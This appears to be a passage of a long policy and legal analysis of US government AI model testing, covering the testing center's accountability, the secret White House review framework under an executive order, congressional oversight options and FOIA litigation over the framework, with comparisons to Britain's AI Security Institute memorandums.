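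Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, mainly about restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models. They also asked which agencies evaluate models, what part the center plays, and how the administration records officials' informal requests for changes to a model in keeping with FOIA and the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to document their decisions. If officials request a change by telephone and nobody writes it down, there will be no record to release under FOIA.

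Khanna's letter to Lutnick ten days later was the most direct. He asked for the "specific justifications" for removing the documents about the testing agreements, blocking assessment reports and ousting two directors of the center. The White House had forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Khanna requested answers by 1 September.

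The recipients of these letters did not have to reply. Individual members of Congress can ask for information, but they generally need a committee's authority to issue a subpoena, and the majority party controls the committees. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs were already promising to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

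### A unit without a statute

The center has no statute of its own. A secretary of commerce created it, and a successor changed its name and priorities. Bills to give it a permanent legal basis had not passed when Tom's Hardware covered the May agreements in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Congress has therefore never listed the center's duties, required it to report regularly on its tests or given its director a fixed term. According to Transformer, neither federal officials nor the developers are legally obliged to listen to the center. The center appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

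The center has the ordinary duties of a federal office. FOIA and the Federal Records Act apply to it as part of NIST. The Commerce Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, can audit it. Congressional committees can summon the secretary of commerce or the director of NIST, who has also been the center's acting head since Fall left. These duties allow outsiders to obtain an explanation, but only if someone asks. A statutory duty to report would require the center to explain itself even when no member of Congress was interested.

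Congress could also make part of the center's funding conditional on a report about the agreements. In a letter to appropriators, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) noted that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion for the year and allocated $10 million of it to the center. Transformer put the center's total closer to $15 million because it also had a loan from a federal technology fund. Cutting the budget would be a poor sanction, since most of the legislators who complain about missing reports also want more testing.

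Responsibility for the center became less clear in the autumn. According to an October report by *The Information*, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official told *The Information* that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that center staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

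Outsiders can still scrutinize the center after the change, because FOIA covers the offices that Kratsios and Cairncross lead and both men hold posts that require Senate confirmation. But FOIA does not apply to the president's closest advisers, and White House staff have often refused to testify before Congress. An informal arrangement also adds to the problem of many hands, since Lutnick is still formally responsible for the center. If he tells a committee that the White House decided what to publish, and the White House replies that the center belongs to the Commerce Department, neither will have explained the decision.

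### The administration's reasons and the companies' support

The administration presents these changes as coordination. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told *The Wall Street Journal* in June that many agencies were contributing to a "whole-of-government effort" on AI. A White House official told *The Information* that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown why the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions. Some observers quoted by the Associated Press thought this could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

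The executive order gave several agencies overlapping work, and some officials complained in June that it had assigned a new group to do what the center already did. A single chain of command could prevent duplicate tests and give the center's findings more influence than they had in June.

Coordination does not explain the silence very well. Officials reportedly stopped the assessments only while agencies implemented the executive order, and the White House finished its framework by 1 August. Three months later, the Associated Press found that the reports had not resumed. Security could be a better reason, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks might help an attacker, although the center published such an account for Kimi K3, including its success rate at developing working attacks. Officials may have good grounds for treating American models differently, such as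 promises to the companies or secret findings, but they have not stated them publicly.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Other critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, though outsiders would have difficulty detecting it.

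The companies have defended the center. OpenAI spoke to administration officials about preserving the center's power and in June called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the center's sophisticated testing. In 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that working with the institute strengthened the company's ability to find and reduce risks.

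OpenAI backed the center after the center had published assessments for years, which weakens the argument that developers will cooperate only in secret. But this support does not show that the tests are strict. The executive order had raised the prospect of reviews by security agencies, and analysts told *The Wall Street Journal* that companies might worry about those agencies delaying their products. A developer could reasonably prefer a small civilian unit that has technical skill but no power to stop a release.

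### The British memorandums

Britain has gone further than the United States in publishing documents. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, one with OpenAI that July and one with Google DeepMind in December. All three are non-binding and deal largely with economic and public uses of AI, such as improving government services, attracting investment and supporting science. They also provide for cooperation with the AI Security Institute.

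The institute, which belongs to the same department, does not depend on these memorandums for access to models. FedScoop reported that the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, eight months before the government published its memorandum with the company. The institute must have obtained the model under some other understanding, written or unwritten. The government has not published the working terms of its access, so it is unclear how much notice companies give, what level of access they provide, and whether they can object to publication.

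The institute also shared the results of that test with its American counterpart, under a memorandum between the two institutes. Information obtained under a company's agreement with one government can thus reach another, and someone who had read only the company's agreement might not realise this.

Like the testing center, the British institute has no statute of its own and no direct regulatory powers, but it has far more money. The Associated Press put the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer counted the loan as well and estimated that the British institute had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer also thought the institute had more influence within government, partly because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

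UK AISI's publications show a pattern similar to the American one. In July 2026 it published cyber test results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, and said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once the weights were available. It needed no confidential agreement with a developer to run those tests. The public relies heavily on American companies' own safety documents for UK AISI's findings about their unreleased models.

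In Britain, members of Parliament can put written questions to the technology secretary, who is responsible for the institute, and a select committee can call officials to give evidence. Ministers normally have to reply but may withhold confidential commercial or security information. A person refused a document under the Freedom of Information Act can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order its release. In the United States, only a court can order an agency to release a record.

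The British law exempts from disclosure any information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whatever the public interest in releasing it. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, so the department might be able to withhold much of the record of a cyber test even if the company did not object.

### What a vague memorandum achieves

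The table compares what outsiders can learn about the arrangements in each country.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the agreements | No known release | Three general memorandums published |
| Detailed testing terms | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Legal force | The 2024 memorandums were non-binding; NIST has not stated the force of the May 2026 agreements | The published memorandums are non-binding |
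| Statute for the testing body | None | None |
| Who can order disclosure | A federal court | The Information Commissioner, subject to appeal and, in some cases, a ministerial veto |

A general memorandum is of some use to outsiders because it shows who signed and what they hoped to gain, and gives members of Parliament a specific text to ask about. The British documents also show a possible conflict of interest, because the government tests these companies' models while hoping for their investment and wanting to use their products. Officials might not publish a damaging test result while they were negotiating with the company over a data centre.

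NIST's press release of May 2026, however, was more informative about the testing than the British memorandums, even though the agreements behind it were secret. It gave the number of evaluations and disclosed that companies supplied models without their usual safeguards. Publishing an agreement therefore does not guarantee that the public will learn more from it than from an ordinary announcement. Neither kind of document resolves the main difficulty under Bovens's definition, which is that nobody can ask whether a company broke its promise to hand over a model in time if the promise does not specify a time.

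Governments could publish procedural terms, such as the length of access, a company's right to correct factual errors in a report or an expiry date, without describing any model or test. Companies might still object because they would face criticism whenever they missed a published deadline, though that criticism is the main way publication would improve accountability.

Because the British government published its memorandum with OpenAI, anyone can also compare it with a revised version if that is published too. The testing center revised its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before May 2026, but the public still does not know what either company gained or gave up.

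## The unpublished White House framework for reviewing AI models

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which required officials to write the White House framework, is public. Outside the government, only the companies that officials consulted or briefed appear to have seen the framework itself. Five senators wrote to the administration with questions on 3 August 2026, the day the White House announced that the framework was finished. Congress knew that the framework existed, which agencies were responsible for it and what it had to cover. Most members knew much less about SHAMROCK before 1975. The framework is therefore a fair test of how much legislators can find out about a confidential security agreement.

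### The order, step by step

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the review. NIST, the testing center's parent agency, and several White House officials only had to be available for consultation.

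Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its own model scored. The order does not provide for an appeal.

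Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design "with AI developers". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners that will use the model early.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually place them before the model's public release. The order does not limit how long these partners may have the model before the public does. It also gives no criteria for choosing them beyond two broad aims, secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive such models. Early access could be valuable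 because a partner can find and fix weaknesses in its software before attackers have a comparable tool.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But section 5 expressly preserves the powers that officials hold under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer has to consider those powers too.

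The order does not specify what happens if a review finds a serious danger. It requires no report to Congress or outside audit, and it sets no end date for the framework. Section 5 also rules out any right that anyone could enforce against the government, so a developer whose model leaked during a review could not sue for breach of the order, though it might have a claim under trade secrets law.

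### Which parts the order made secret

The order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the benchmarking process. Section 3(b) mentions confidentiality and nondisclosure as conditions on the government's access to models. Those conditions protect a developer's information while officials handle it, but they do not require officials to withhold the framework from the public.

Officials could still have classified the framework by a separate decision, if it met the legal standard. The administration's statements about whether they did are hard to reconcile. In August, the White House official quoted by Axios referred to unclassified documents when defending the decision not to publish, but by 30 October the government was withholding the text partly under the FOIA exemption for classified records.

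### What is known about the finished text

Nearly everything reported about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. The last column of the table draws on what they told Axios in August and September.

| Subject | Text of the order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models under review | Those the NSA director designates for their cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
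| Open-weight models | No mention | Outside the framework; nothing in it restricts them after release |
| Stage of development | A developer can ask about a model "under development" | Officials want versions as close to release as possible |
| Reviewers | Three lead agencies | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
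| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | Names unknown; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |
| Incidents before release | No mention | No process for companies to report them publicly |

The reported definition of a covered model is broader than the order's because it refers to national security risks in general, but narrower because it leaves out open-weight models. The sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The vagueness may be innocent, since the exact threshold is part of the classified benchmark, which officials could not have shown to company staff who lacked clearances.

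Second-hand accounts also leave basic terms unclear. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, who would then lose full use of their model for up to a month. But the order lists insider risk among the conditions on government access, so the limit may apply to government employees instead. Reading the unpublished text would probably settle the question.

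Reports of what AI companies saw, and when, are hard to reconcile. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that the same companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that companies reviewed a "current draft" on 4 August and that it was unclear whether the text was final, although the White House had called it complete.

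Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Axios noted that they are largely relying on memory because they could not copy the final text. This makes it harder even for the companies to hold the government to its side of the arrangement. A developer that believes officials kept its model too long, or showed it to the wrong people, has no copy of the terms to cite.

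### The reasons for secrecy and who bears the cost

The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports two secondhand justifications for not publishing the framework: that national security requires withholding it, and that the document is still evolving.

National security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is also a good reason to keep secret how models are stored, because the Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems full of sensitive model details could become a target. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the secrecy, accepted there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none "to hide how the program works".

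The second justification is weaker, because agencies often publish drafts and revise them, as NIST does with the testing center's guidance. In a new programme, officials may reasonably want to correct mistakes after the first few reviews without a public argument over each change. But secrecy causes more problems when the text is changing, because a company briefed in August cannot tell whether the terms it remembers still apply.

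Smaller developers have the most to lose from this uncertainty. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. However, Forlini's sources said that several smaller companies and Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, attended the August meeting.

Being outside the framework may help open-weight developers, because they face fewer obstacles while they try to catch up, but they could also lose customers who prefer officially approved models. They do not know whether they could choose to submit a model. The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering adding open models later, so these developers may have to prepare for rules they have never read. Leaving open models out also affects security, because a developer cannot recall weights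 once people have downloaded them, which makes a review before release more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

### What legislators and campaigners asked for

The five U.S. senators who wrote on 3 August asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On procedure, they asked what the standards were for judging a model to be a national security risk, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could submit evidence or appeal.

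The senators asked the right questions to establish whether companies are treated fairly, but they did not ask for the framework itself, perhaps because Axios did not report the decision to withhold it until the day after their letter. They also did not write to the director of the NSA, who decides which models qualify.

The senators argued that opaque rules would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that customers chose those models more for their price, though he agreed that unpredictable policy made the problem worse. The case for publishing the framework does not depend on the senators' argument.

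In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that officials might withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and "operational details". The request for operational details is probably too broad, since it could include how officials store the models. The organisations pointed out that Congress was considering its own rules for AI and would have to write them without knowing what the government was already doing.

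Five days later Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models and two other AI subjects, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Such a briefing would let every senator question officials, but senators could not share the classified parts with voters or with outside experts who might notice an error. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that in October two Democratic senators asked what influence the industry had on the framework.

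The administration does not appear to have publicly answered any of these letters, though it may have done so privately, and there is no public sign that Schumer's briefing took place. It has not published the framework, although Semafor reported that officials told companies in August that they would hold a public event to promote it later that month.

### What Congress can do without a new AI law

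The letters from legislators about the framework all came from the party then in the minority, and officials could ignore them. A stronger option for the minority is a 1928 law that requires executive agencies to give information to any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. The law would cover the Treasury, CISA and the NSA more clearly than it would cover White House offices. But administrations of both parties have resisted such requests, and the courts have not settled whether members can enforce them. An appeals court let a suit to enforce one proceed in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2023 after the members dropped the case.

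Hearings depend much more on the majority, because a committee's chair sets its agenda. In a June statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify. She objected that companies could ignore the review process whenever it became inconvenient. As a minority member, Warren could not schedule a hearing herself.

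A subpoena legally requires a witness to appear or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, while Senate chairs usually need a committee vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. Enforcement is slow when the executive branch refuses to comply, as it did during the SHAMROCK inquiry of 1976. The chamber can vote to hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil suit can take years.

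Congress can also attach conditions to funding. It could forbid the agencies to spend anything on the framework until two or three committees had received the text. This requires a law, but legislators can put the condition in a spending bill that the president needs. The minority party has some influence too, because such bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A committee can also demand the text in the report that accompanies the bill. The report does not bind the agencies, but they usually comply because they will ask the same committee for money the next year. A strict funding condition could halt the reviews, so legislators who want more testing would probably start with the report.

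Congress could also oversee the framework in secret. The law requires the president to keep the two congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, though it is unclear whether testing a commercial model counts as one. These committees write an annual bill on the intelligence agencies. Sen. Mark Warner said in *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) that the order repeated proposals from the last three of these bills that the Senate committee had passed. A future bill could require the NSA to give the committees the framework and a yearly list of the models it has designated.

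No committee appears to have said publicly that it has read the framework. Warner, the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, signed the letter of 3 August (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026), which is the best evidence that the intelligence committees had not been told much by then. This evidence is weak, because he may have wanted a public answer to something he already knew. Officials could also have briefed the committee since. If a few members have read the text, what they know may not be passed on to later members, just as what two chairmen knew about SHAMROCK in 1948 was not.

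### After the November elections

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and their committee chairs will then be able to schedule hearings and start the process of issuing subpoenas. They could use these powers to demand the framework, but the election did not oblige the White House to release it voluntarily. If Republicans had kept both chambers, Congress might have gone no further than the senators' letters.

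House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill before the handover. The bill would establish the testing center by statute and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Congress would then have a regular occasion to question the director about the center's work, but the director might know little about the framework because the order gave three other agencies the main responsibility.

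The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). After officials met the companies on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

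The accord is voluntary, and none of those deadlines involves a report to Congress. But a journalist can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be newsworthy. Nobody outside the framework can ask a question as precise about the government's 30-day reviews. The public therefore knows more about how the companies have promised to police themselves than about how officials will examine their models.

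### Private drafting sessions and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates outside groups that advise the government. It requires them to announce their meetings, normally open them to the public, keep minutes and have a balanced membership. Officials can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets. If the act had applied to the framework, smaller developers and researchers might have been able to follow parts of the drafting and comment on them.

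Officials consulted companies in private. In late April the national cyber director's office held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On 19 May it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the planned order, according to *The Information*, as cited in Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The July edits and the 4 August meeting followed.

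Private consultation alone does not create an advisory committee. In a 1993 case about President Clinton's health care task force, a federal appeals court held that a group needs some organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose to count as one. Officials who collect opinions from companies one at a time have not formed such a group. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the same court held that outsiders who took part in the meetings were not members unless they had a vote or a veto over the group's decisions.

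These rulings make the framework difficult to challenge. The companies appear to have submitted their edits separately, the guest list changed between meetings, and officials made the final decisions. A challenger could reply that the order told officials to design the framework with developers, and that a voluntary scheme fails if the leading companies reject it. The companies would then have something close to a veto in practice, but a court would probably look for a formal one. The case would be stronger if records showed that the three companies that edited the draft had met regularly and agreed on joint changes. Nobody appears to have sued over the framework on this ground.

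A lawsuit over a Pentagon project is about to test the act on a group that looks much more like a committee. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to study new military technology and recommend a strategy. Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich lead it under a Pentagon official. Three watchdog organisations sued on 2 November, alleging that the project had broken the act's rules on open meetings, records and balanced membership. Two of them, Public Citizen and the Project on Government Oversight, had also signed the September letter about the framework.

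On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records, including emails, text messages and drafts, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The order also covers material held by MITRE, the nonprofit contractor running the project, whose record-retention policy the court had not seen. Jackson has not decided whether the act applies, and nobody has to publish anything yet. The project's recommendations are due on 28 January 2027, so a ruling might come after Hegseth has received them. The plaintiffs have asked the court to stop the Pentagon from relying on advice produced in breach of the act.

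Project Meridian has named leaders, a single task and a deadline for joint recommendations. The framework's drafting sessions seem to have had none of these, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not show that those sessions were unlawful. It might encourage officials to consult companies separately instead of naming a committee, which would leave even fewer records of what each company requested.

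The preservation order is still relevant to the framework because drafts, edits and meeting notes would show what the companies changed, which is what the two senators wanted to know in October. If a court ever treated the drafting group as an advisory committee, the public could request the papers that officials shared with it, including the July draft. But the government could withhold them under the same exemptions that apply to FOIA requests, so a judge would still have to decide whether the secrecy was justified.

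## Two lawsuits for the documents: Google and the NSA, and the White House framework

The legislators who wrote to the administration about the White House framework could not compel an answer, but a person who requests a document under FOIA can sue if the agency refuses. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's summary of the law in a case about Justice Department records, the judge reviews the refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and requires the agency to justify its secrecy. But in national security cases, judges usually accept an agency's sworn explanation if it is logical or plausible. Two advocacy groups have used FOIA to seek records of security arrangements between the government and technology companies, one in 2010 and the other in 2026.

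### A request about Google and the NSA

In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had tried to get into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. On 4 February *The Washington Post* reported that Google was arranging for the NSA to help it analyse the attack. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, sent the NSA a FOIA request the same day.

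EPIC asked for any draft or final cybersecurity agreement between the NSA and Google. It also asked for their communications about encryption in Gmail and Google's online document service. Google had begun encrypting Gmail by default only after it announced the attack, and EPIC wanted to know whether the NSA had played any part in the earlier decision not to. The suspicion was reasonable because the NSA protects some communications and intercepts others, which gives it opposing interests in how well a popular email service is encrypted.

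The NSA gave a Glomar response, which is a refusal to confirm or deny that requested records exist. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist later requested records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would not confirm that it had any. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, restated the rule that grew out of that dispute, which lets an agency respond this way if merely acknowledging the records could harm an interest that a FOIA exemption protects.

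### Why EPIC lost

EPIC sued and lost, first in the trial court in 2011 and then in the D.C. Circuit in May 2012. The NSA relied on Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects. Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 provides that no law requires the agency to disclose its functions or activities. The appeals court reasoned that Congress had already judged such disclosures potentially harmful. The NSA therefore had to show only that answering EPIC's request would reveal something about its activities, not that the disclosure would cause harm.

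The court accepted an NSA official's sworn explanation of what the agency could reveal by confirming or denying that it had records about Google's security. One of the NSA's jobs is to protect the government's information systems, which include commercial products, so it looks for weaknesses in those products. If it admitted to having the records, outsiders might learn that it had investigated the attack and thought government systems were at risk. If it said it had none, they might conclude that it had not been concerned.

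EPIC had a better argument about any unsolicited messages from Google, since a company's decision to email the NSA is not an activity of the agency. The judges replied that acknowledging such messages could still reveal how the NSA had responded. They added that companies might hesitate to contact the agency if a FOIA request could expose the contact. EPIC also asked that the NSA at least search its files and release anything harmless. The court held that no search was necessary, because whether the records existed was itself protected.

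Press reports did not help EPIC, nor did former NSA director Mike McConnell's public comment that cooperation between the agency and companies like Google was inevitable, because only the government can officially acknowledge a government secret under FOIA. Judge Walker had been more generous in *Hepting*, where he also considered AT&T's public statements about itself.

The court's reasoning is convincing for records about a particular attack, because attackers would like to know whether the NSA had noticed them. It is less convincing for an agreement, because an attacker would have learned little just from knowing that the NSA and Google had signed one. The testing center and its British counterpart have since announced such agreements in press releases. But section 6 covers all of the NSA's activities, so the court had no reason to treat an agreement differently.

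### What the released emails showed

In May 2014 Al Jazeera America published emails that the NSA had released under FOIA. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director until that March, had exchanged them with two Google executives, Eric Schmidt and Sergey Brin. The emails concerned the Enduring Security Framework, a programme in which officials and technology executives discussed security threats, often in classified briefings. Alexander wrote that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the chief executives of 18 companies had launched it in 2009, the year before Google announced the attack.

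In June 2012, about seven weeks after EPIC lost its appeal, Alexander invited Schmidt to a classified briefing in California on threats to mobile devices. He mentioned that a group made up mainly of Google, Apple and Microsoft had recently agreed on security principles. Schmidt answered warmly but said he would be on the East Coast that week.

The emails confirmed that the head of the NSA was in direct contact with Google's leaders about security. They did not include an agreement about the 2010 attack or explain Google's decisions on encryption, so EPIC's main questions are still unanswered. But they weaken the claim that acknowledging contact with a company is harmful in itself. The NSA might reply that the risk had fallen by 2014, particularly after Edward Snowden's leaks the year before revealed far more about its dealings with technology companies.

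The Enduring Security Framework continued after the disclosure, and the NSA now describes it on its website and publishes security guidance under its name. Many companies have since been willing to associate with the agency openly, although the court had worried that companies would avoid it if their contacts became known.

### Protect Democracy's request and the government's reply

On 7 August 2026, four days after the White House said its framework was complete, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records in six categories. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's text, the companies that had joined or been considered, and the legal authority for the framework. It also covers equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

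Protect Democracy told the court that the national cyber director's office had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and that the other three agencies had not addressed the substance of the requests after three weeks. The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value within weeks, because each new model would go through the review before the public knew the rules. The group asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month.

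The two sides reached an agreement instead, and on 15 September they told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes.

The narrowed list no longer includes a request for the names of developers that take part in the framework. Protect Democracy could still learn some of those names if it obtained the letters about trusted partners, which the government addressed to AI companies.

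*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), subtitled "Very partly", reported that the government had released 132 pages. The framework itself remained secret. On 30 October the cyber director's office wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding all 30 records it had found under the narrowed request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this refusal came despite the September agreement.

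The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it withholds and the exemption it claims. It is named after a 1973 case brought by Robert Vaughn, a law professor seeking government reports on personnel management. An appeals court observed that requesters can hardly dispute what an agency says about a document they have not seen, and required the agency to provide more detail.

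According to Bot Mutiny, the index lists the framework as a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The index also lists a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, which discusses legal authority. The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered frontier model early.

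The earliest of the 28 messages dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the procedure for choosing them. The government offered only the draft order as a record of its legal authority for the two programmes, and no entry on the list corresponds to terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Those terms may not exist in writing, or the agencies may have searched in the wrong place. Protect Democracy could ask the court to examine the search.

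The government might also have argued that FOIA does not cover the Office of the National Cyber Director. The law does not apply to White House units whose only function is to advise the president, and Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* argued in 2021 that the office was such a unit because its director had no independent legal power. But the office's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) proposed its first FOIA regulations in March, and the office relied on exemptions in its October letter. If the office changed its position, the Treasury and the Commerce Department would still be subject to FOIA, but they might not have a copy of the framework.

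### Exemption 1: when did the framework become classified?

The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the seven pages. It needs only one valid exemption for each passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three to obtain the whole text.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526 of 2009. An authorised official must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. In a case that the Department of Justice (2025) summarised, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defended its refusal by citing the order and its category for intelligence activities.

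In the framework case, the government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This wording does not quite match any of the three classification levels in the 2009 order, which refer to "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage". The mismatch may only be careless drafting, but the government will have to tell the court which level it chose and who chose it.

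The strongest reply is that the framework may have been unclassified as late as 3 August, when an anonymous White House official spoke to a reporter about not broadcasting unclassified documents. Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was unclassified. If that is right, officials classified it after 3 August, and Protect Democracy's request arrived only four days after that date. But the official may have been speaking loosely, and an anonymous remark to a reporter is weak evidence of a document's legal status.

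Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a document after somebody has requested it, but they must consider each document individually. The head of the agency, the deputy head or a designated senior official must take part personally or direct the decision. The rule is meant to stop an agency from classifying documents just to deny a FOIA request. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

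Breaking the rule on timing would not guarantee release. Courts have been reluctant to order the release of sensitive information over a procedural mistake alone, and they often let an agency correct it. A late classification might make a judge doubt the government's explanation, but it probably would not win the case by itself.

Officials showed the framework's text to company representatives on 4 August. If it was already classified, everyone who read it needed a security clearance and a reason to know its contents. Officials stopped the visitors from copying it, as they would with a classified document, but they might have done the same with an unclassified text they feared would leak. The government could clear this up by stating when it classified the framework and whether all the visitors had clearances.

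Protect Democracy also says in its complaint that it wants only the procedure, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House argued that parts of the evaluation had to remain secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. That is a reason to redact some passages. Classified documents normally carry a marking on each paragraph, so if officials prepared this one correctly, its markings show which paragraphs are unclassified. To withhold all seven pages under Exemption 1, the government would have to show that every paragraph is classified.

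Still, this is probably the government's best ground for withholding the framework. A judge is unlikely to overrule a detailed statement from a senior official explaining how an adversary could use a description of the review. FOIA does not let the judge weigh the public interest against properly classified information.

### Exemption 3: does the information-sharing law cover a government procedure?

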